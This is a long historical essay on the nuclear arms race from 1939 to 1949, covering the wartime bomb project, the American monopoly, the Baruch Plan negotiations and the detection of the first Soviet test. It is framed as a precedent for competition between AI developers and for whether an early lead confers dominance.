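# The nuclear arms race after the first atomic bomb as a precedent for AI racing

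## The question, and the wartime race that serves as the baseline

The nuclear arms race was the Cold War competition in nuclear weapons between the United States and the Soviet Union. The United States exploded the first atomic bomb in the New Mexico desert in July 1945, in the Trinity test, and dropped two bombs on Japan the following month. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. Both countries then developed the much more powerful hydrogen bomb and missiles to carry it, and together they built tens of thousands of nuclear weapons. People who think about AI policy often turn to this history because companies and governments now compete over AI, and some of them expect it to shift the balance of power as nuclear weapons did. The lessons people draw from it depend partly on whether they focus on the wartime effort to build the first bomb or the decades of competition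 that followed.

Two AI safety researchers, Rohin Shah and Daniel Filan, ran into this ambiguity while discussing AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019), an interview Shah had given that August. In it, Shah explained why he did not expect competition to make AI developers reckless. He doubted that a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as capable humans) would have a finish line. One side might have more capable systems than the other, but it could never say that it had won. The exception would be a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals, and Shah said he would be surprised if the first human-level AI gave anybody one.

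Filan discussed parts of the interview with Shah in a private chat, then posted the chat in the comments on the LessWrong article *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism*. Filan objected that nuclear arms races have no finishing line either, and that this is a bad sign, since nobody in such a race ever feels free to slow down and test for safety. This confused Shah, because it seemed that a country wins the nuclear arms race once it has a bomb it can drop on another country. Filan answered that if you have bombs that can reach me, I can build enough to destroy all of yours. You then build more because you fear losing the ones you have, and I do the same. Filan's historical example was the missile gap, the mistaken American belief from 1957 to 1961 that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles.

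Shah agreed that the competition went roughly like that once the first bombs existed, but he had been thinking of the race to build the first one. He added that the United States should arguably have used its lead to prevent any further bombs. Filan still found it more natural to see one long race than several short ones, because the major powers never seemed to relax before they had large arsenals. Filan acknowledged that this impression might come from knowing mostly the American side. Shah had thought that people who say "nuclear arms race" mean the race to the first bomb. After another commenter said they had only seen the phrase used for the later buildup, Shah conceded that he was probably wrong, including about what other people meant by it.

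That settles the usage, but not the factual question of whether competition over a strategic technology is fiercest before or after the first breakthrough, meaning the first working example. For nuclear weapons, that was the Trinity test.

The answer would matter for AI because methods for preventing loss of control may well be immature when transformative AI arrives, and it would then make a difference whether rivals were easing off or speeding up. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct or stop the AI systems they have built, and transformative AI is AI that changes the economy or the balance of power about as much as the industrial revolution did. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, told the podcast host Rob Wiblin that perhaps a year or less could separate the automation of AI research from uncontrollable superintelligence (AI far more capable than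 humans in nearly every field), and that much of the protective work would have to happen in that time.

### The weapons, and how to judge the intensity of a race

The bombs of 1945 were fission bombs, also called atomic bombs, which release energy by splitting heavy atoms. Schwartz (1998), in *The Hidden Costs of Our Nuclear Arsenal*, put the force of the Hiroshima bomb at 15,000 tons of TNT. A hydrogen bomb uses a fission explosion to set off fusion, the joining of light atoms, and can be up to about a thousand times as powerful as the first bombs. The American officials and scientists who argued in 1949 over whether to build one called it "the Super".

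At first only aircraft could deliver these weapons. Long-range missiles later cut the trip between continents from many hours to about half an hour, which gave each government a new reason to worry that the enemy might destroy its weapons before they left the ground. The remedy is a second-strike force, meaning nuclear weapons that would survive an enemy's first attack and could be used to retaliate. Deterrence depends on this ability, as Luisa Rodriguez noted when introducing a podcast interview on AI and nuclear weapons. Filan's reasoning depends on it too. A country with only a few unprotected bombs still has good reason to build more.

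Race intensity, or how hard rivals compete, has three parts: the resources they commit, the pace at which they develop and deploy weapons, and the risk they accept in order to go faster. These need not peak at the same time. Spending tends to be heaviest while a state is building factories, and the weapons come later, sometimes in large numbers after the construction budget has begun to fall. The American wartime project spent about half its money in 1944 but had no bomb until the middle of 1945. One side can also speed up without much extra spending if it copies what the other has already shown to work.

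Risk follows yet another course, because it depends on how frightened a government is and how well it understands the technology. A young programme can face a very large risk, as when American physicists had to work out during the war whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. A state that has stopped enlarging its arsenal may still run high risks by keeping its weapons ready to fire at a few minutes' notice. A race's peak in spending could therefore come at a quite different time from its peak in near-disasters.

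### Fear of a German bomb

The wartime race is the natural baseline for all three measures because it is the race Shah had in mind. It began in December 1938, when the German chemist Otto Hahn found that uranium atoms could split, a result he published almost immediately. According to the philosopher Toby Ord's *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022), German officials had held a secret meeting on fission by the end of April 1939, and a secret project in the war office followed at once. In August, Leo Szilard, the Hungarian physicist who had thought of the nuclear chain reaction six years earlier, urged Albert Einstein to write to President Franklin Roosevelt to warn him, and Einstein did. Roosevelt replied in October that he had set up a committee to study uranium. Historians at the US Department of Energy write that he believed the country could not risk letting Hitler be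 the only one with atomic bombs.

The fear of a German bomb was reasonable given what people knew at the time. German physicists had a head start in the research, and the Germans quickly rebuilt a Norwegian plant that made heavy water, a material useful for reactors, after Allied saboteurs and bombers damaged it, as HistoryNet recounts. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History also lists a strong industrial base, sufficient materials and the interest of military officers among Germany's advantages. In *Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, the historian Mark Walker finds it difficult to imagine the American government putting so much labour and money into such a futuristic weapon without credible reports of a German project. If Walker is right, the United States needed to believe it had a rival in order to start, but that doesn't settle whether it needed a real one.

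Germany may have reacted in a similar way, on even thinner evidence. Werner Heisenberg, the German project's leading physicist, wrote after the war that his government had become interested because of news that the American military was funding atomic research. Literary Hub's *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb* points out that Washington had allocated no funds for a bomb when the war broke out, so it is unclear what news he meant. Political scientists call it a security dilemma when one state's measures for its own safety make its rival less safe, so that both arm. Hardly any such measures existed in 1939, and rumours alone seem to have had some of the same effect.

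### A slow start and a very fast finish

Despite the alarm, the American effort was run for about three years by a committee that Ord calls badly run and poorly funded. British scientists were ahead on the theory and sent the Americans their MAUD report, which concluded that a bomb was feasible. The committee's chairman filed it away without showing it to his scientists. Progress came only after Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, flew over to find out why nobody had answered.

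In October 1941, the date historians often give for his approval of the bomb, Roosevelt approved only research and development. According to the Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb*, he met Vannevar Bush, the government's chief organiser of wartime science, on 9 October and told him to move as quickly as possible within that limit and find out whether a bomb was possible and what it would cost. Production would need a further decision. The next month a scientific committee estimated that separating enough of the right kind of uranium would cost $50 million to $100 million. (By Ord's breakdown, separation ended up taking about 60% of the whole budget, which would be roughly $1.1 billion.) Roosevelt returned the report with a handwritten "OK" in January 1942, after the United States had entered the war, and approved the full effort on 28 December 1942. Atomic Archive's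 *The Manhattan Project* describes that last decision as inevitable by then, since a series of smaller ones had already committed the country.

The resulting Manhattan Project was enormous in absolute terms. By Ord's count, the American programme spent $1.83 billion up to the end of August 1945, which is about $20 billion in 1996 dollars. The Congressional Research Service (2009) put the total at $22 billion in 2008 dollars, and Ord put it at $30 billion in 2016 dollars. The project's share of the economy is a safer guide to its size, and both sources put that at about 0.4% of gross domestic product (GDP) in the peak year. In June 1944 the project employed a little over 125,000 people, almost one in every thousand living in the United States. Because working conditions were bad and turnover was high, around half a million people worked on it in all.

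The Manhattan Project was small compared with the rest of the war effort. Ord calculates that its whole cost equalled nine days of American war spending, and that the country spent nearly three times as much on clothing for the war. The Congressional Research Service puts the project's peak at 1% of federal outlays. The Apollo moon programme reached the same 0.4% of GDP, but because it did so in peacetime, this was 2.2% of outlays. Comparisons with peacetime budgets need to account for the fact that a government already spending without much restraint could build the bomb without giving up much else.

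Spending also understates the importance of the scientific work, which accounted for about 8% of the total cost. Ord argues that able scientists were the tightest constraint, because no country could have found many more of them during the war and other projects, such as radar, needed the same people.

The Manhattan Project's pace is perhaps its most impressive feature. Six and a half years passed between the discovery of fission and a working bomb, but the United States was seriously committed for only the last three. To save time, it tried several ways of producing bomb material at once, before anybody knew which would succeed, and developed two types of bomb in parallel, finishing the first of each within three days of the other. Ord attributes this to a willingness to spend and a strict timetable that required the bombs to be ready before the war was over. That deadline would have put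 pressure on the project even if no one else had been building a bomb.

### The missing rival

By the spring of 1942, according to the Department of Energy, the Americans had gone from too little money and no deadlines to plenty of money and too little time, and the race for the bomb was on. Germany was then dropping out. In June 1942 its leaders considered a full bomb programme and decided against it. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, and the physicists thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and other arms production needed the labour and materials. Accounts differ slightly on the date. According to Atomic Archive, the German programme was foundering by the middle of 1942, while according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb*, the Germans concluded by the end of that year that a bomb project was unlikely to succeed.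 In both accounts, research continued but never became an industrial effort.

The German programme was far behind the American one. The Americans achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction in a reactor in December 1942. The Germans still had not done so in February 1945, when they first tried an efficient layout. Ord notes that they came very close, a few weeks before Allied troops overran them.

None of the other powers was close to building a bomb either. Britain had a serious programme but joined forces with the United States. Japan had about 100 researchers. The Soviet Union cut back its work when Germany invaded in 1941, and in 1943 it had about 20 scientists and 30 support staff on the project.

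The Americans took a long time to find out how far behind Germany was. Ord is surprised that the United States and Britain, which started their programmes largely out of fear of Germany, appear to have done so little spying on the German one. That changed late in the war. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, set up an intelligence unit, the Alsos Mission, to learn how far the Germans had got. When Allied troops took Strasbourg in November 1944, the unit found a large collection of German scientists' papers there. Its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, concluded that Germany had no atomic bomb and was not likely to have one in any reasonable time. Houghton, in a University of Maryland dissertation, counts this as an intelligence success. The assessment was correct, but it came more than two years after the German decision.

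The project did not slow down. The historian Alex Wellerstein, quoted by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, argues that its purpose had gradually changed from deterring Germany to building a weapon for first use, with Japan replacing Germany as the enemy. Some scientists objected, including Szilard, who had done as much as anyone to get the work started. In July 1945 he circulated a petition against using the bomb unless Japan had first refused to surrender. Wellerstein attributes the objections of people like Szilard to the change in the project's aim rather than to a change of heart.

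Groves would have disputed that anything changed. In a memorandum to the Secretary of War on 23 April 1945, which the Institute for Energy and Environmental Research (IEER) reproduces in part in *Always the Target*, he wrote that the target "is and was always expected to be Japan". Germany was about to collapse by then and Japan was the only target left, so "always" may owe something to hindsight. A government can also build a weapon out of fear of one enemy while its planners expect to use it on another. Either way, the news from Strasbourg removed the original reason for hurrying but not the others. The United States was still at war with Japan. More than half of the money had been spent by the end of 1944, most of it on plants that now existed and only had to run. Stopping would have saved comparatively little and given up a weapon that was months away.

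About 99% of American spending on the bomb came after Germany had decided not to compete. Ord dates the major American commitment from September 1942, when Groves took charge and the project received high priority. The previous three years had cost $15 million altogether. For most of the time after September 1942, the Americans sincerely believed that they were in a race and might be losing it, but for the last nine months they had intelligence that they were not. The project therefore sets a very high baseline for resources and pace, though it had no close rival for much of its life. The Soviet Union, an American ally, followed the project more closely than any other government did. It had some extremely well-placed spies but very few people working on a bomb of its own.

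## The American monopoly, 1945 to 1949

On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin expanded the small Soviet bomb project by setting up a Special Committee to build a bomb, and he put his secret police chief, Lavrentii Beria, in charge. During the same months, the United States sent its soldiers home, and many of the scientists who had made the bomb went back to their universities. The period from July 1945 to August 1949, when only the United States had nuclear weapons, is called the atomic monopoly. It shows what a leader and a follower each did once everybody knew that the technology worked.

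### The Soviet crash programme

Stalin's project grew from about 50 people in 1943 to several hundred thousand. The CIA estimated in 1950 that it employed between 330,000 and 460,000 people, most of them in uranium mining. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) cites one historian's estimate that the project cost more in absolute terms than the American programme. Conversions from roubles are rough, but the burden was almost certainly heavier for the Soviet Union, because its economy was much smaller and it was rebuilding after the German invasion.

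Soviet scientists also had an advantage over the Manhattan Project because they knew that a bomb was possible and roughly how to make one. They did not have to guess which ways of producing bomb material would work, as the Americans had, and Stalin decided to copy the American process. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, the weapons laboratory in New Mexico, had already given Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb.

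In August 1945 the American government published the Smyth Report, a semi-technical account of how the bomb worked and how the project had developed it. The Soviet secret police translated it and printed 30,000 copies. General Groves had supported publication, partly to justify the project's cost and partly to set a limit on what scientists could discuss in public, and he thought the report would be of little use to the Soviets. The first edition mentioned an unexpected "poisoning" of the plutonium reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, where a by-product had built up and stopped the chain reaction. Groves cut the passage from the second edition, but Soviet readers compared the two and noticed the omission.

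A committee of the US Congress concluded in 1951 that espionage had saved the Soviet Union at least eighteen months, and the historian David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb*, estimates one to two years. Historians could say little with confidence until Soviet sources began to open up in the late 1980s. Before that, Holloway told the Nuclear Museum, he relied on official statements, opaque military writing and whatever the American government released about Soviet forces. Some of the newer sources also need care. Pavel Sudoplatov, a former KGB officer, alleged in his memoirs that the Danish physicist Niels Bohr had passed secrets to Moscow. The claim was so controversial that the Cold War International History Project's *CWIHP Bulletin 4* (1994) examined the report on Bohr that Beria had sent Stalin in 1945.

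Espionage shortened the American monopoly, but if Holloway is right, the Soviet Union would have had a bomb by about 1951 without it. Even with stolen documents, the Soviets had to obtain uranium and build and run reactors, and in 1946 their engineers were still struggling with their first experimental reactor and with separating uranium on a large scale.

Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two senior organisers of wartime science, advised in September 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. Groves was far more confident that the American lead would last. He wrote in 1948 that comparing Soviet industry with American industry was like comparing an oxcart with an automobile, and he believed that the Soviets would need a revolution in extraction techniques to use their supposedly poor uranium ores. One early American war plan assumed that the monopoly would most probably last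 until 1956. Some policymakers were so sure of the American lead that they opposed a programme to detect Soviet tests.

### The American run-down

With that much time apparently available, the United States disarmed. *Atomic Cowboys* (Battle, 2026) reports that the planned military budget for 1946 fell from $70 billion to $49 billion, with only $15 billion planned for the following year. By 1947 the air force had cut its groups, the main combat units, from 230 to 55, and it rated two of them operationally effective.

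Los Alamos declined too. *Atomic Shield* (Hewlett and Duncan, 1972), the official history of the Atomic Energy Commission, describes the laboratory of early 1947 as a shell of the wartime organisation. Most of its well-known scientists had left in 1945, and those who stayed worked in dilapidated temporary buildings and lived in housing that had been substandard even during the war. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory during the war and now chaired the commission's scientific advisers, told them in February 1947 that nobody had really explored new weapons for seventeen months. The advisers debated whether to move the laboratory.

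The Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency, took over from the army on 1 January 1947 and spent its first months finding out what it had inherited. At Hanford, the graphite in the three plutonium reactors had swollen with use and was bending the tubes that held the uranium. All three reactors risked becoming inoperable within a few years, and production had already dropped to a fraction of its wartime rate. On 3 April the commissioners took a short report to President Harry Truman. They told him that the supply of bombs was very small, but they had left the number out of the report, and the chairman, David Lilienthal, gave it aloud. They also told him that none of the bombs was assembled. The civilian teams who knew how to assemble them had broken up, and the army had not finished training replacements. Truman had been president for almost two years, but he was visibly shocked.

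Declassified figures put the American stockpile at two bombs in 1945, nine in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. The number Lilienthal gave that afternoon can't have been much more than a dozen.

The United States would have had trouble delivering even these. In 1946 it had created the Strategic Air Command for long-range bombing, but by 1947 the command was at half strength and had 22 B-29 bombers that could carry an atomic bomb. The Atomic Energy Commission kept the bombs, and until the end of 1947 it did not tell most of the officers planning the attacks what the weapons could do. A 1947 plan called Broiler assumed that at least 100 bombs would be available. Battle found that air force leaders quietly accepted that some crews would have to fly one-way missions, because the B-29 lacked the range to return. They often did not know where their targets were either.

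The recovery began before the Soviet test. In early 1947 Oppenheimer's committee gave weapons priority over reactors for electricity, though Hewlett and Duncan write that most members did so out of duty rather than enthusiasm. In *Building a strategic air force*, the air force historian Moody (1995) dates the decision to build a strong atomic striking force to the end of 1947. He attributes the decision to the general rivalry with the Soviet Union, and its timing to the slow postwar reorganisation of the armed forces, rather than to any particular crisis.

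In April and May 1948 Los Alamos tested three new bomb designs at Eniwetok, a Pacific atoll, in a series called Sandstone. The bomb used on Nagasaki had squeezed a solid plutonium core with explosives. The new designs left a gap around the core, so the surrounding metal gathered speed before striking it. Some also combined plutonium with enriched uranium. This was useful because the uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, were running well, but the only existing bomb that used their uranium was the very inefficient Hiroshima type. The first Sandstone shot yielded 37,000 tons of TNT equivalent, against about 20,000 for Nagasaki. The better designs also needed less of the scarce nuclear material per bomb, so the same production could supply more bombs.

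The Nuclear Weapon Archive reports that the new cores raised the stockpile's total explosive power by 75%. It also reports that Los Alamos had been developing both ideas during the war and would have introduced them if the war had continued into the autumn of 1945. The Americans took about two and a half years to test improvements that had been a few months away, which is probably the clearest measure of how much they slowed down.

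The tests also showed how limited American readiness still was. Tension over Berlin was rising that spring, and Lewis Strauss, a commissioner, warned against sending all the assembly teams to Eniwetok, where a surprise attack on a few ships could cripple the country's ability to assemble its bombs. Officials briefly discussed postponing the tests.

Truman still kept his limit on military spending. The services asked for $29 billion for the 1950 fiscal year and calculated that they needed $23.6 billion just to maintain what they had. Truman sent Congress a budget of $14.24 billion. Battle writes that Truman feared that appearing to rearm would provoke the Soviets into war, a concern that reflects the security dilemma. This restraint had no visible effect on Stalin's bomb programme, which had been running at full speed for three years.

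### The offer to give up the bomb

The United States also offered to give up its monopoly by treaty. In January 1946 the State Department asked a committee to work out how. Its leaders were Dean Acheson, the department's second-ranking official, and Lilienthal, who had not yet joined the Atomic Energy Commission. The committee relied on consultants led by Oppenheimer, and their report came out in March.

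The consultants believed that inspection alone would not work. Reactors for electricity and plants for bombs use much the same materials, so inspectors would have to watch every mine and factory in countries with good reasons to cheat. The Acheson-Lilienthal report therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations that would own the world's uranium and run every activity with a possible military use, from mining to the production of bomb material. Countries could still run power reactors on "denatured" fuel from the authority, though the consultants were wrong to think that such fuel could not be used in a weapon. The authority would spread its plants among many countries, so that if one government seized those on its territory, the others would have plants of their own to fall back on.

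The order of events was harder to settle. Both countries would first disclose information about their atomic work and then hand over their facilities, both in stages. The United States would give up its bombs last. The report did not specify when the United States would have to stop making new ones.

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American position at the United Nations. Baruch kept the international authority but left most mining and refining to private companies. He also wanted to begin with a survey of Soviet uranium resources, before the United States revealed anything comparable. According to OSTI's *international control*, Acheson and Lilienthal's group had deliberately avoided the subject of punishment so as not to suggest mistrust of the Soviet Union. Baruch's best-known change was to demand specific penalties for violations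 and to insist that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape them. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), the United States would in return eliminate its whole stockpile once the authority could ensure that no other state was able to build a bomb.

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later, on 19 June 1946, with a plan that reversed the order. All countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each government would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would stay. As with the American plan, the other side would have to take the main risk first. Only the United States had atomic weapons to destroy, so it would have disarmed before anybody could verify that the Soviet Union was not building a bomb.

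Moscow had reasonable objections to Baruch's version. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, made several of them in July. He thought the Soviet Union's only bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium resources, and that Baruch was asking it to give up both before the Americans decided whether to continue. Inspections could also have given the American air force the target list it lacked. The United States and its friends dominated the United Nations, and a Soviet physicist advising Gromyko's delegation expected any international authority to be American in practice. *Pravda* asked why the Americans should keep making bombs through most of the process.

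Soviet cables show that the Soviet position shifted slightly that autumn. In November Vyacheslav Molotov, the foreign minister, told Stalin that the Americans were gaining politically because the Soviet proposals said nothing about international control. Stalin let him add permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system to the proposals. But Holloway, in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, doubts that this means the two men thought an agreement was possible or even desirable. Stalin wanted a coherent counterproposal to help deny the United States any political benefit from its monopoly while his own programme went ahead. At the end of December the UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet veto in the Security Council ensured that nothing came of them.

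Baruch could have made a better offer, though it might still have failed. He would have given up almost nothing by dropping his demand about the veto, since the only serious answer to a major violation was war, which no veto could prevent. He could also have offered an early halt to bomb production, which would have answered the criticism in *Pravda*. The United States had nine bombs in 1946 and was adding very few, so it would not have given up much. But American officials were guarding the size of the stockpile as one of their most important secrets, and negotiating over it might have revealed how small it was.

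Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that any one of several causes would have been enough to bring about failure. Their most convincing point is that any inspection scheme open enough to reassure Washington would have exposed the Soviet Union to attack and, in Stalin's eyes, threatened his regime. They think an agreement might have been possible only in very different circumstances, such as if Stalin had died in 1945 or the two countries had been roughly equal in military strength. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up building his own bomb. This is hindsight from a loyal official, but it is consistent with the creation of the Special Committee ten months before Baruch's offer. Neither country paused its programme during the negotiations.

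### Why the lead did not become dominance

Shah suggests that the United States should have used its lead to prevent any further bombs, an idea that had supporters at the time. James Forrestal, the first secretary of defense, wrote in 1947 that the years before any rival could attack with weapons of mass destruction were "our years of opportunity". Several generals favoured using force to stop the Soviet programme, among them Carl Spaatz and Curtis LeMay, who took over the Strategic Air Command in 1948. In *If Russia Strikes* (1949), the military analyst George Eliot proposed that the United States threaten to drop atomic bombs on Soviet atomic facilities unless Moscow accepted the Baruch Plan.

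The British philosopher Bertrand Russell usually argued that the West should, as part of a larger plan for world peace, threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control. Zaidi and Dafoe quote a listener who remembered him saying in a speech that America should attack before the Soviet Union had the bomb. That is one person's undated recollection, though newspapers reported something similar from a talk he gave at Westminster School in London in November 1948. Russell denied for some years that he had supported such a policy, then acknowledged it in a BBC interview in 1959.

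John von Neumann, a mathematician who had helped design the plutonium bomb, is supposed to have said that if others proposed bombing the Soviets tomorrow, he would ask why not today. *Life* magazine printed the remark in February 1957, just after his death, and dated it to 1950. If that date is right, he made the remark after the Soviet Union had the bomb, so it is poor evidence of what anyone proposed during the monopoly.

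A preventive war would have been very hard to fight. The United States had few bombs and did not know where most of the Soviet atomic facilities were. A limited strike would probably have turned into a general war. The Soviet army had 175 divisions in 1948, plus 75 from eastern Europe, and Battle counts fewer than 20 European and American divisions facing them. American planners expected to retreat to the Rhine while the bombers attacked. According to Zaidi and Dafoe's rough account of the war plans, the Soviets would have occupied Europe and parts of Asia for at least a year, and the war would have killed millions of Soviet citizens and hundreds of thousands or more among America's allies.

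A preventive war also faced political obstacles. American voters wanted the troops home, and public support for such a war began to grow appreciably only after 1950, when the Soviet Union could retaliate. Some officials thought that alliances and economic aid to western Europe could contain the Soviet Union without a war. Others considered an unprovoked attack contrary to American principles. It is hard to tell how much this moral objection mattered by itself, because nobody had to weigh it against a plan that was likely to work.

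Overconfidence about how long the monopoly would last probably mattered as much as any of this. A government that expects to keep its monopoly on the bomb until the mid-1950s has no reason to start a terrible war in 1948. Better intelligence about Soviet progress would have made the case for a strike more urgent, and Zaidi and Dafoe think it might have made a strike a realistic option.

Milder pressure also achieved little. In September 1945 James Byrnes, the secretary of state, reportedly told Molotov that if he kept stalling, Byrnes would pull an atomic bomb out of his hip pocket. By December Byrnes had concluded that the bomb was not helping him negotiate, and he turned to international control instead. The monopoly may have made Stalin more cautious about starting a war, but it did not make him give way over eastern Europe or halt work on a Soviet bomb. Anyone who expects the first state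 with AGI to dominate the others has to explain why the American lead, which looked decisive in August 1945, gave the United States so little control over its main rival.

To dominate the Soviet Union, the United States would have needed a large arsenal, a force able to deliver it and a public willing to fight. The public was unwilling, so the United States let the arsenal and the delivery force run down. After the first atomic bomb, the United States slowed while the Soviet Union accelerated. The American slowdown was deepest in 1946 and 1947. In the two years to the summer of 1949, the stockpile grew thirteenfold, mostly because of better designs and a worsening quarrel over Europe. Concern among American officials that a Soviet bomb was close had little to do with this growth.

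## The Soviet test of 1949 and the expansion of warhead production

At seven in the morning on 29 August 1949, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, Soviet scientists exploded a plutonium bomb on top of a tower. The bomb was nearly a copy of the one dropped on Nagasaki, and its yield was slightly more, equivalent to 22,000 tons of TNT. The designers had worked out a more advanced bomb but put it aside because the Americans had already shown that the older type worked.

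Stalin did not announce the test because, according to the nuclear historian Burr (2009), Soviet leaders feared that news of a Soviet bomb would give the United States a reason to speed up its own work. They did not know that the Americans had a way to detect the test.

### How the Americans found out

The American detection system was barely ready. Dwight Eisenhower, then the army's chief of staff, had given the air force the job in September 1947, and an interim network was running routinely only by the spring of 1949. A nuclear explosion in the open air throws up radioactive particles that the wind can carry for thousands of miles, and the network's weather planes carried paper filters to catch them.

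On Saturday 3 September, one of these planes flew from Japan to Alaska. A filter that had spent three hours in the air at 18,000 feet, east of the Kamchatka Peninsula, was very slightly more radioactive than the threshold for an official alert. This was the 112th alert, and the previous 111 all had natural causes. A second filter from the same flight gave a much higher reading, and the air force sent up more planes. As Hewlett and Duncan describe, by early Wednesday a laboratory had found isotopes in the samples that come from splitting atoms, which ruled out a natural cause but not a reactor accident.

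The scientists needed more samples to tell whether the debris came from a bomb or an accident, but by Friday evening the cloud had crossed North America and was heading out over the Atlantic. Carroll Wilson, the general manager of the Atomic Energy Commission, telephoned the British government's representative and asked for help, although sharing the information may have broken American law. British planes went up at once instead of waiting for their next routine flight, which was five days away. Burr thinks important evidence might have been lost without the call. Rainwater that the US Navy had been collecting in Alaska and Washington also contained debris from the explosion.

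Together, the samples showed that the device was a plutonium bomb with a layer of uranium around its core, and that it had exploded in the last days of August. On 9 September the CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, gave President Truman a cautious report of "abnormal radio-active contamination" over the northern Pacific. He listed an atomic explosion in Asia first among the possible causes (Burr 2019). Five days later most officials who knew of the evidence accepted it, though Louis Johnson, the secretary of defense, still had doubts. A panel of scientists under Vannevar Bush then reviewed the findings and agreed with them.

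Truman told the public about the test on 23 September. The *Statement by President Truman in Response to First Soviet Nuclear Test* (1949) disclosed only that an atomic explosion had occurred in the Soviet Union "within recent weeks". Truman added that the United States had always expected other countries to develop atomic energy eventually. The Soviet government responded by trying to give the impression that it had had the bomb since 1947. It later learned from its spies in the British embassy how the Americans had detected the test.

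### Why the estimates were late

American officials had expected a Soviet bomb, as Truman said, but not in 1949. In October 1946, CIA analysts predicted that the Soviet Union would have one between 1950 and 1953. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) shows that their estimates then became more precise but less accurate. In December 1947 they doubted that a bomb was possible before 1953. In July 1948 Hillenkoetter sent Truman an *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, which gave mid-1950 as the earliest remotely possible date and mid-1953 as the most probable. The analysts repeated this forecast on 24 August 1949, five days before the test, and again on 20 September, when the air force had been tracking the debris for more than two weeks.

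The analysts' main mistake was to conclude from prewar geological surveys that the Soviet Union did not have enough uranium for a large programme. By 1946 it was already mining usable deposits in the Ural Mountains. The United States and Britain did control nearly all the known rich ore, some of which was more than half uranium, while Soviet ore often contained only 1% or 2%. Western governments also restricted exports of equipment that might help the Soviets process their ore.

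Western intelligence had good evidence that it was underestimating the Soviet nuclear program. In December 1946 a chemical engineer in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that a local plant had begun making very pure metallic calcium, which can be used to extract uranium metal from ore. By January the plant was shipping 30 tons a month, while total American output was 3 to 5 tons a year. Nobody knew of a non-nuclear use for so much calcium of that purity. Shipping documents showed that some of it was going to a uranium plant near Moscow, and wartime aerial photographs of the factory supported the engineer's production figures.

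The analysts calculated that this was enough calcium to produce as much as 60 tons of uranium metal a month. In June 1947 they acknowledged that the shipments pointed to two large plutonium reactors, but argued that a project of this size could not exist because the Soviet Union lacked the ore. They therefore used their estimate of the reserves to reject the best evidence that the estimate was too low. Henry Lowenhaupt, a CIA scientist at the time, attributed this to hubris. Steury suggests that the analysts may also not have known what to do with reports from spies, since most of them were physicists and engineers used to hard data.

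The analysts also used the Manhattan Project as a timetable. They believed that in mid-1947 the Soviets had at best a small experimental reactor, like the one the Americans had started in December 1942, and added the time the Americans had needed to get from there to a bomb. They did not allow for the advantages of going second, such as the Smyth Report and the stolen designs. In July 1950, several months after the arrest of Klaus Fuchs, the CIA's analysts still did not believe that espionage had helped the Soviet programme.

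Even so, the analysts' worst case in June 1947 was a Soviet bomb by January 1950, only four months after the actual test. They would have done much better to take that calculation seriously than to keep refining their estimate of the most probable date. They may also have paid too little attention to the question. None of the roughly 80 formal estimates that the CIA office produced between 1946 and 1949 was devoted to the Soviet bomb. Berlin and the possibility of a communist election victory in Italy seemed more urgent.

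Hillenkoetter told a congressional committee in October that the estimate had been off by only "a few months". This was true of the earliest possible date it gave. Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the committee, then read out the most probable date, which was off by almost four years.

American officials had overlooked the Soviet programme because they could not see the uranium, but after the test some estimates exaggerated Soviet capability. In early October, air force intelligence reported that Soviet bombers could already carry atomic weapons to the north-western United States and return home, and could reach targets further east on one-way missions. Burr finds that this had little to do with the actual situation. The Soviet Union had only a handful of deliverable bombs by the end of 1951 and did not start producing them in quantity until 1953.

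### What was already under way

The American expansion began more than a year before the Soviet test. Hewlett and Duncan recount that in March 1948 the American commander in Germany warned Washington that war might come very suddenly. The Soviet blockade of Berlin began that June. After the Berlin crisis, the Atomic Energy Commission decided to add a third gaseous diffusion plant at Oak Ridge. Such a plant pumps uranium gas through a long series of porous barriers. The lighter atoms, which are needed for a bomb, pass through slightly faster, so the gas gradually becomes richer in them.

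In May 1949, three months before the Soviet test, the Joint Chiefs of Staff concluded that the armed forces needed far more bombs than the plants could supply. Meeting their request would require building a fourth gaseous diffusion plant and redesigning one of the new plutonium reactors at Hanford. *President Truman to the Executive Secretary of the National Security Council*, a letter of July 1949, put the cost of the new plants at about $300 million, with another $60 million a year to run them. The military wanted to reach its new targets by January 1956.

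Truman called the proposal a "sharp acceleration" and asked a committee to examine it. Its members were Johnson, David Lilienthal of the Atomic Energy Commission and Dean Acheson, who was now secretary of state. Truman wanted to know whether the existing programme was adequate and whether cuts elsewhere in the defence budget could pay for a larger one. He also asked how such a visible increase would affect the international situation, a question that again raised the security dilemma.

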